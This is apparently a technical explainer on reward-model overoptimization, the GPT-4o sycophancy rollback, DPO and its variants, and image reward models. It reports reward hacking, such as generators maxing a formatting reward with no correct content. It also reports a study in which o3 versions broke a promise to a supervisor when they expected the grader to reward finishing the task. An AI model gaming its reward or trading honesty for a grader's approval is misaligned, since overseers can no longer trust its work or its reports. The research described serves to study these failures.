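Formatting and style can also become repetitive. In *Helping or Herding?*, chat assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, perhaps because shorter summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

**Confident error** is harder to notice. Fein's team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. A generator trained on such scores can raise its score by leaving out expressions of doubt, whether or not its answer is correct.

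**Flattery** can lead a reward model to score a user's wrong answer above the correct one. Fein's team took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong answer 24–63% of the time. The oldest model did worst, at 63%, but a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI still reached 58%.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

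OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

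OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, with the thumbs ratings as its main example. Its account includes no experiment that separates their effects and no description of how the primary reward signal worked. The case is good evidence that a new reward signal can upset the balance among existing ones, but weaker evidence about how much harm the ratings would have done alone.

OpenAI's tests before release also missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and users' choices between answers, so, like the new reward signal, it probably counted a user who enjoyed being agreed with as a success.

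### Staying close and stopping early

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but it may help less than its popularity suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only limited how far the generator moved from its starting model, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

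A strong penalty also blocks useful changes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that preventing overoptimization with a single reward model required a penalty weight of 0.2, and that weight significantly reduced the generator's final quality.

Stopping training early saves computing, but the developer needs to know when quality has peaked and can't tell from the reward model's score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends a separate judge that isn't used in training. It describes a failure in which the text degrades into nonsense or loops while the reward holds steady or climbs, and only the judge's score falls.

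A judge model trained on the same preferences may share the reward model's errors, so it is safer to have people compare the outputs. Comparing 500 pairs at each of ten checkpoints would take 5,000 judgments and cost $500 to $3,350 at the prices in the earlier budget. Each win rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble can catch errors that only some of its members make. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways to combine the scores of five reward models. One takes the average, and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

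$$r(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(x,y),\ldots,r_5(x,y)\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the five scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the five models all score answer A close to 2, but give answer B scores of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 2. B has the higher average, 2.2, only because one model gave it a 6. With $\lambda=0.5$, the disagreement penalty lowers B to about 0.3 and leaves A near 2. Ranking the answers by their lowest score also puts A first.

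The tests used a gold model in place of human raters, and some of them flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate noisy raters. With best-of-N sampling, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the two more cautious methods did not. With PPO, those two methods prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of quality at a penalty weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed.

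*Helping or Herding?*, which used human labels, reported less encouraging results. Ensembles beat single reward models, and they worked best when each member came from a separate pretraining run. But generators still produced stock formats and badly judged lengths, because all the members of an ensemble made the same mistakes.

Each model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can distort the result when scores are combined. The lowest of five scores, for example, may simply come from the model with the lowest zero point. The researchers fixed this by adding a loss term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

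Five scalar models would cost about $300 per million outputs at the earlier estimate of $60 each. Memory can be a bigger constraint during training, and separate pretraining runs are far too expensive for most developers. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, such as giving one shared network several scoring heads or training a small set of LoRA weights for each member. It cites a comparison in which the LoRA version prevented exploitation better.

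### Fresh labels and retraining

On-policy comparisons, the usual remedy for stale labels, also reduce overoptimization. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta d\log k.$$

In the example above, with $\beta=0.2$ and $d=4.5$, a second round would add 0.62 to the peak score of 0.90, but a fourth would add only 0.26.

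*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four such rounds, also with shrinking gains. The generator had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled outputs for 1,000 prompts per round. After a single round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. With retraining, it stayed positive even at that divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

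Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels. Restarting the generator from its supervised fine-tuned version every time was safest. When the team continued from an overoptimized generator instead, its outputs lost variety, and its average gold score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth round.

The labels in this experiment were simulated, so they cost almost nothing. A full refresh in the earlier budget example cost $15,000 to $100,500, and at that price a fourth round may be hard to justify.

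### Correcting one bias at a time

A length penalty may replace one bias with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added such a penalty while training a small Llama model with GRPO. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers' explanation is that a confident tone still raised the score when length no longer did.

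They also prove that no test on a fixed set of outputs can reliably distinguish a real fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of those outputs. The tester has to examine what the generator writes after optimization and measure several traits at once. None of the 30 published fixes they reviewed included the evidence needed to confirm that it had worked.

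Another approach edits the reward model's internal representation. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the final hidden state that distinguished padded answers from concise ones, and removed it. In best-of-64 tests, this lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method didn't solve flattery, because reducing the reward models' preference for answers that agreed with users who were wrong also reduced their preference for answers that agreed with users who were right.

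### Failures that any imperfect target shares

Some of these problems come from learning a score from people's choices. The reward model can pick up raters' preferences for agreement, confidence and length, and its scores can become erratic on outputs unlike its training data. A program that checks a final answer against the known correct one has neither problem.

But a generator can also exploit a hand-written rule. *What Broke & Why* describes training in which the reward for correct formatting reaches its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy stays at 0, because the generator has learned the required layout without any useful content. Rewards for keywords or length can produce repetitive loops if the KL penalty is weak. When GRPO itself makes answers longer, the remedy is to change how the algorithm averages its loss over tokens; better preference labels wouldn't help.

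Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to side with its grader, whatever kind of grader it is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while company leaders preferred finishing the task. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

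| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it predicted the grader would reward. The grader in the documents was an automated system for scoring code, not a reward model trained on human preferences, so replacing a reward model with an automatic check would not by itself prevent this behavior.

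## Training the generator directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator with almost the same loss used to train reward models. The generator has no separate reward model to exploit, but the form of the loss can still make it worse as training continues.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual RLHF objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, it is

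$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

To find the best generator, define a new distribution that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

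$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best generator is $\pi^*$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it was under the reference model.

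Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it is hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different answers of 100 tokens. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

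$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big).$$

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the generator in training, $\pi_\theta$, and looks for the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. This generator's implicit reward for an answer is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

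and the loss for one pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score $r$ replaced by the implicit reward $\hat r$.

Rafailov's team also proved that this form of reward loses nothing important. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same best generator, and exactly one function in each such family has the form of a log-ratio. But the equivalence with RLHF holds at the ideal optimum, and it assumes that Bradley–Terry describes the raters, that the comparisons determine the reward, and that training finds the best solution. Most of DPO's problems start with the limited set of pairs available in real training.

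### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The part in square brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front weights each pair by how wrong the implicit reward currently is. It starts at 0.5, rises toward 1 if the implicit reward increasingly favors the rejected answer, and falls toward 0 if the reward increasingly favors the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the generator's text could degenerate in a simpler version without this weight.

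Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, relative to the reference model, training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 3. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.47. The weight on the pair has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38.

If both log-probabilities fall, by 4 and by 9, the difference is still 5, so the margin and the loss are the same as before.

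| Change for preferred answer | Change for rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Preferred answer is now |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | as likely as before |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 7.4 times as likely |
| −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 55 times less likely |
| −4 | −34 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 55 times less likely |

In the last row, the loss is very low, but the generator has become much less likely to write the answer the rater preferred. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the lost probability has gone to other answers, which the rater may never have seen.

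### Why both answers can become less likely

Training can make the preferred answer less likely, even though the gradient contains a term that raises its probability. If the generator had one adjustable number for each answer, a small step on a single pair would always make the preferred answer more likely, but a real generator uses the same weights to write both answers. If the preferred answer is a polite refusal and the rejected one is a curt refusal, they have much in common, so making the curt one less likely can make the polite one less likely too.

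Researchers call this effect likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that it can move probability to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred answer. In an experiment that trained a language model to refuse unsafe requests, the shift undid some of the model's existing safety training. The effect was strongest for pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations, and removing those pairs prevented the damage.

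A second explanation draws on work by Ren and Sutherland, summarized in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026). They found that the push against rejected answers dominates DPO's gradient and concentrates probability on whichever token is already most likely at each position. This does little harm if the most likely continuation is good, but in mathematics, where few answers are correct, the probability can easily end up on wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

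Training directly on preference pairs can make the preferred responses much less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of summaries and checked all 92,900 preferred summaries in the training data. After one epoch, the trained model gave a significant share of them a far lower probability than the reference model did.

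*ACPO* (2026) recorded a milder case in a model that answers questions about images. The average implicit reward of the preferred answers rose early in training, then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means that an answer is more likely than it was under the reference model, so the preferred answers had lost only part of their earlier gain. Nearly all of the final margin came from making the rejected answers less likely.

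Some decline in the likelihood of the preferred answers is unavoidable in the usual setup. Developers often prepare the reference model by fine-tuning it on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's samples equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is zero at the start and can only become negative as the generator changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared this average with the quality of the generator's summaries. Quality first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, then got worse. A falling likelihood alone is therefore not a reason to stop training, but a developer should check which answers are replacing the preferred ones.

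The simplest remedy is to add a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards the generator for making the preferred answer likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, which used such a term, preferred answers mostly kept their likelihood, but the study did not include a run without the term, so other factors may have contributed.

### What DPO saves and what it still needs

The last stage of RLHF with PPO uses four networks: the generator, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the reward model helps train the value function as well as the generator. DPO needs only the generator and the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for every pair in advance and then remove it from memory.

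The memory this saves can be roughly estimated for networks with 8 billion parameters. Each network in training takes about 128 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter, for its weights, gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Each frozen network takes about 16 GB, or 2 bytes per parameter. These figures leave out the memory for processing the text itself.

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
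|---|---|---|---:|
| PPO | Generator, value function | Reward model, reference model | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Generator | Reward model, reference model | 160 GB |
| DPO | Generator | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored log-probabilities | Generator | None | 128 GB |

DPO takes half the memory of PPO, but most of the saving comes from dropping the value function, which GRPO also does. DPO needs only 16 GB, or 10%, less than GRPO because it removes the reward model. Memory is therefore a weaker reason to choose DPO than it was in 2023, when PPO was the standard alternative.

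DPO also avoids sampling during training. PPO has the generator write new answers throughout training, one token at a time, while DPO processes each existing answer in a single pass. At the rate assumed in the earlier scoring estimate, writing a million answers of 500 tokens takes 69 GPU-hours, or about $120. The larger benefit may be simpler software, because a developer can run DPO with much the same code as supervised fine-tuning, without connecting a fast text-generation system to the training system.

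The third saving is the reward model's training stage. Skipping it saves little computing but spares people the longer work of tuning and testing another network.

DPO still needs preference labels, with their cost and biases, and it still needs the penalty strength $\beta$. In RLHF, a developer can train one reward model and then try several penalty strengths with it, but in DPO $\beta$ also affects how the loss fits the labels, so every new value requires another training run. The developer also has to tune the learning rate and the number of epochs.

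DPO also needs a reference model, ideally the one that wrote the answers in the pairs. Developers who use a public dataset often don't have that model, so Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred answers. This makes the generator more likely to produce answers like those in the dataset, but it adds back a training stage for developers who wouldn't otherwise have fine-tuned.

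The trained generator can score answers through its implicit reward, although this requires running both the generator and the reference model on each answer. The score for a whole answer is more meaningful than the scores for its individual tokens. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the sum of the token scores, so many ways of dividing the credit among tokens fit the labels equally well.

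### What the main variants change

IPO, or identity preference optimization, sets a limit on the margin. When every label for a pair favors the same answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin is enough. The generator can then move very far from the reference model whatever the value of $\beta$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that a separately learned reward normally restrains this process, and that DPO loses that restraint. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and uses a squared loss,

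$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

which is lowest when the difference between the log-ratios is exactly $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this target is 5, the same difference as in the worked example. Changes of +2 and −3 therefore give an IPO loss of zero, and so do falls of 4 and 9. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, IPO controls the ratio between the two answers but not how far each one moves from the reference model. It repairs the endless growth of the margin and leaves likelihood displacement alone.

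KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization, does not need pairs. Each training example is one output labeled desirable or undesirable, and the loss is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that this makes the data requirements simpler. A company could train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would be much easier to collect than comparisons. But the model would also learn any biases in those ratings, including any preference for flattery. KTO also still needs a reference model.

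SimPO, or simple preference optimization, removes the reference model. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token of the answer under the generator itself, and its loss trains the generator to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a set margin. Averaging keeps long answers from being at a disadvantage, since every extra token lowers the total log-probability. Without a reference model, however, SimPO no longer follows from the RLHF objective, and its loss doesn't measure how far the generator has moved from its starting point. Developers have to limit that change through the learning rate and the length of training.

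ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage and drops the reference model. One term of its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and the other raises the odds of that answer relative to the rejected one. The first term works directly against likelihood displacement. However, developers cannot tune the two stages separately or reuse one fine-tuned model for several preference experiments.

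*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct using AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to chat prompts. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for answer length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
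| ORPO | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |

Plain DPO did well against methods meant to improve on it. SimPO scored slightly higher, but its 90% confidence interval on Arena-Hard overlaps with DPO's. The test didn't measure KTO's main advantage, the ability to learn from unpaired data, because the data came in pairs. A different base model or more tuning could also change the ranking. The reward model ArmoRM labeled the dataset, so these direct methods still depended on a trained reward model.

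### Overoptimization without a reward model

In their first paper on DPO, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one training run and asked whether it was a form of overoptimization. Some of the same researchers tested this a year later in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, an older method whose loss is zero beyond a fixed margin. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

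The win rate rose and then fell as the generators moved further from the reference model, much as it does when a generator trains against a reward model. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter generators reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data. Further training increased the KL divergence and made the summaries worse. A developer who habitually trains for a full epoch could therefore pass the peak without noticing.

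Larger generators deteriorated less. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter generators moved further from the reference model than larger ones did and began to deteriorate almost at once. IPO kept generators closer to the reference model than DPO did, and the largest generator trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This supports the argument for limiting the margin, even though IPO scored below DPO in the later comparison on chat prompts.

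The formula from the gold reward model experiment fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for any particular formula.

Length accounted for only part of the overoptimization. Smaller generators and those under a tight KL constraint relied more on length, possibly because it is an easy pattern to learn from the pairs. Adding a length correction to DPO did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

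For DPO and SLiC, the usual training measurements (the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward put in the right order) had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. So although DPO doesn't require sampling during training, a developer still has to have the generator write new answers at several checkpoints and have people or a separate judge compare them.

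The cause differs somewhat from that in RLHF, where the generator writes unfamiliar outputs and the reward model scores some of them too highly. In DPO, the pairs provide too little information about answers outside them. The paper gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference model makes A and B equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the generator also makes them equally likely. A generator that writes A and B half the time each meets this condition, but so does one that writes A and B equally rarely and almost always writes C, which nobody has rated.

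The same two labels would also give a reward model no information about C. But a generator's probabilities have to add up to 1, so pushing A and B down together pushes C up. The researchers confirmed this in a small simulated task with a single preference pair, where DPO, IPO and SLiC all made the sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it.

### When the reference model favors the wrong answer

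A more fundamental challenge comes from Yang and colleagues, who argue that DPO and RLHF have the same goal only if the reference model is good enough. To follow the argument, let

$$\delta = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

for any generator $\pi$. It is positive if the generator makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. The formula for the best generator under a KL penalty implies

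$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

According to Yang's team, the equivalence requires $\delta^*$ to be positive for every pair in the data. If the reference model favors a rejected answer too strongly, the reward can't offset that preference, and DPO can reach a low loss while the generator still favors the rejected answer.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward gap is 2 and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −30. The reward raises $\delta$ by 20, so the best generator has a $\delta^*$ of −10 and still makes the rejected answer about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. At this point, DPO's margin is 2 and its loss is only 0.13, so training would look successful from its curve.

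But RLHF also ends up at −10, because the formula describes RLHF's own optimum. Yang's team acknowledges this in an appendix and calls it the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. In the team's view, the methods differ because RLHF's objective makes this trade-off explicit, while DPO optimizes for a different goal that is not apparent from its loss.

The numbers don't support such a sharp distinction. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 2 means that raters choose the better answer 88% of the time. If the labels reflect this, 12% of them favor the other answer, and the average DPO loss at a margin of $m$ is

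$$-0.88\,\log\sigma(m) - 0.12\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is lowest at a margin of 2, which again gives a $\delta$ of −10. The two methods give exactly the same result, even though the reference model does not meet Yang's condition.

They differ when every label for the pair favors the same answer, which is common because many pairs have only one label. DPO's loss then keeps falling as $\delta$ rises past −10 and eventually past zero. Yang's proof that the methods differ relies on this. It raises $\delta$ slightly above RLHF's optimum and shows that the DPO loss goes down. But that step works equally well with an excellent reference model, so it doesn't prove that a poor one causes the difference. IPO was designed to fix this problem of one-sided labels. A reward model trained on the same labels would also keep widening the gap between the two answers' scores unless something limited it.

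The argument is stronger as a warning about the speed of training. By the time DPO has raised $\delta$ from −30 to zero, the margin is 3 and the weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to less than 0.05. Training may well end before $\delta$ gets that far. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) had already made a related point about IPO, whose target is the reference model's $\delta$ plus a fixed amount. With the numbers above, IPO's target would be −25.

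Yang's team also found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The reward raised $\delta$ by only 0.20 on average, while $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69.

This figure is probably weaker evidence of bad reference models than it seems. The probability of a whole answer depends heavily on its length. If each extra token lowers the log-probability by 0.5, a preferred answer that is 60 tokens longer than the rejected one has a $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ of about −30, even with no difference in quality. The reward scale also looks wrong. An average rise of 0.20 at this $\beta$ implies a reward gap of 0.02, so raters would choose the better answer just 50.5% of the time. With a gap of 2 and normally distributed values of $\delta_{\text{ref}}$, the condition would fail for roughly 30% of pairs. That is still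 a lot, but a generator that ranks two long answers wrongly may never write either of them, so misranking them doesn't by itself show that its outputs are bad.

To test the effect on outputs, the team made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which requires a larger margin before the loss becomes small.

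| Share of data used to damage the reference model | DPO | CPO |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. CPO clearly beat DPO when starting from a damaged model, but it had led only slightly, 26.6% to 25.1%, with an undamaged reference model. How much the damage lowered DPO's win rate is harder to tell, because the team had switched to a newer judge for the damaged-model tests and reports no DPO result from that judge with an undamaged model.

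The experiment gives developers good reason to check the reference model before using DPO, and perhaps to require a larger margin if they can't improve that model. It doesn't show that RLHF would have worked better, because the team never ran PPO from the same damaged models.

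## Image generators with and without a reward model

Developers of image generators also choose between a reward model and direct training, but their generators work differently from language models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually, typically over 20 to 50 steps, until a picture remains. Each step takes a full pass through the network. People judge only the finished picture, so developers have to decide how one preference should change dozens of steps.

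### What an image reward model takes

Developers usually build an image reward model from a network that already connects images with text, and train it with the Bradley–Terry loss or a similar one.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the first general-purpose reward model of human preferences for generated images. Hired annotators rated four to nine images for each prompt on realism, harmlessness and match to the prompt, and then ranked them. In two months they produced 136,892 comparison pairs from 8,878 prompts. The model overfitted quickly in training, and the team got its best accuracy by freezing 70% of the network's transformer layers and trying different learning rates and batch sizes.

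The finished reward model agreed with the annotators on 65.1% of test pairs. This is low, but the annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time. Under the simple model of rater agreement used earlier, each label is right about 78% of the time and the reward model ranks about 77% of pairs correctly. The reward model is therefore roughly as reliable as one annotator.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) got its labels from volunteers, who used a web app to generate pictures for free. The app showed them two pictures at a time, and when a user picked one, it replaced the other with a new picture. The team trained its reward model, PickScore, on 583,747 of these choices, without searching for better training settings. Training took under an hour on eight A100 processors, which would cost less than $14 at the rate used earlier.

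PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers. The researchers call this superhuman, but the experts didn't know what the users meant by their prompts. The test set also had only 500 examples, so the lead could be due to chance.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these projects. Its dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and includes photographs as well as generated pictures. Nine to 19 annotators judged each pair, except pairs from the image service Midjourney, for which the team used users' own selections as labels. At $0.10 per judgment, nine judgments for each of 100,000 pairs would cost $90,000. The team used 48 processors to train a reward model built on a vision-language model, a chatbot-style network that can take images as input.

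| Reward model | Comparisons | Starting network | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on HPSv3's test set |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 | BLIP | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 | CLIP | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1,170,000 | Qwen2-VL 7B | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Accuracies on the models' own test sets aren't directly comparable. For example, Pick-a-Pic's scoring gives partial credit for ties, so random guessing scores 56.8%. The last column is a fairer comparison, though it favors HPSv3, whose training data came from the same collection as the test data. It also suggests that image reward models become less accurate as generators change, since the older two were trained on images from older generators.

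The starting network made a large difference. A CLIP network that Ma's team trained on the same data reached only 63.5%. Changing the loss to account for uncertain labels added just 0.6 points.

### How D3PO removes the reward model

To avoid these costs, Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University developed D3PO in 2023, a method that trains an image generator directly on people's choices, without a reward model. With a reward model, they argued, a developer who wants fewer deformed hands would have to collect many images of deformed and normal hands and train a network to tell them apart.

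DPO is hard to apply to diffusion models because it needs the probability of the whole output. The natural substitute is the probability of the whole path from noise to picture, which is the product of the probabilities of all the steps. Yang's team estimated that each step takes about 6 GB of memory during training, even with LoRA. Keeping 20 or more steps in memory at once would take over 100 GB.

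D3PO treats each denoising step as a separate action, like a move in a game. The state $s_t$ consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action $a_t$ is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. Each step gets its own DPO-style loss:

$$\text{loss}_t = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right).$$

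The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the paths to the preferred and rejected pictures. The probabilities are easy to compute because each step draws the next picture from a bell curve around the network's prediction. If $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the predictions of the two networks and $\sigma_t$ is the width of the curve, each log-ratio is

$$\frac{\lVert a_t-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert a_t-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

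The loss falls when the generator gets closer than the reference model to the steps that led to the preferred picture, or further than it from the steps that led to the rejected one. Training handles one step at a time, and Yang's team ran it on four processors with 32 GB of memory each.

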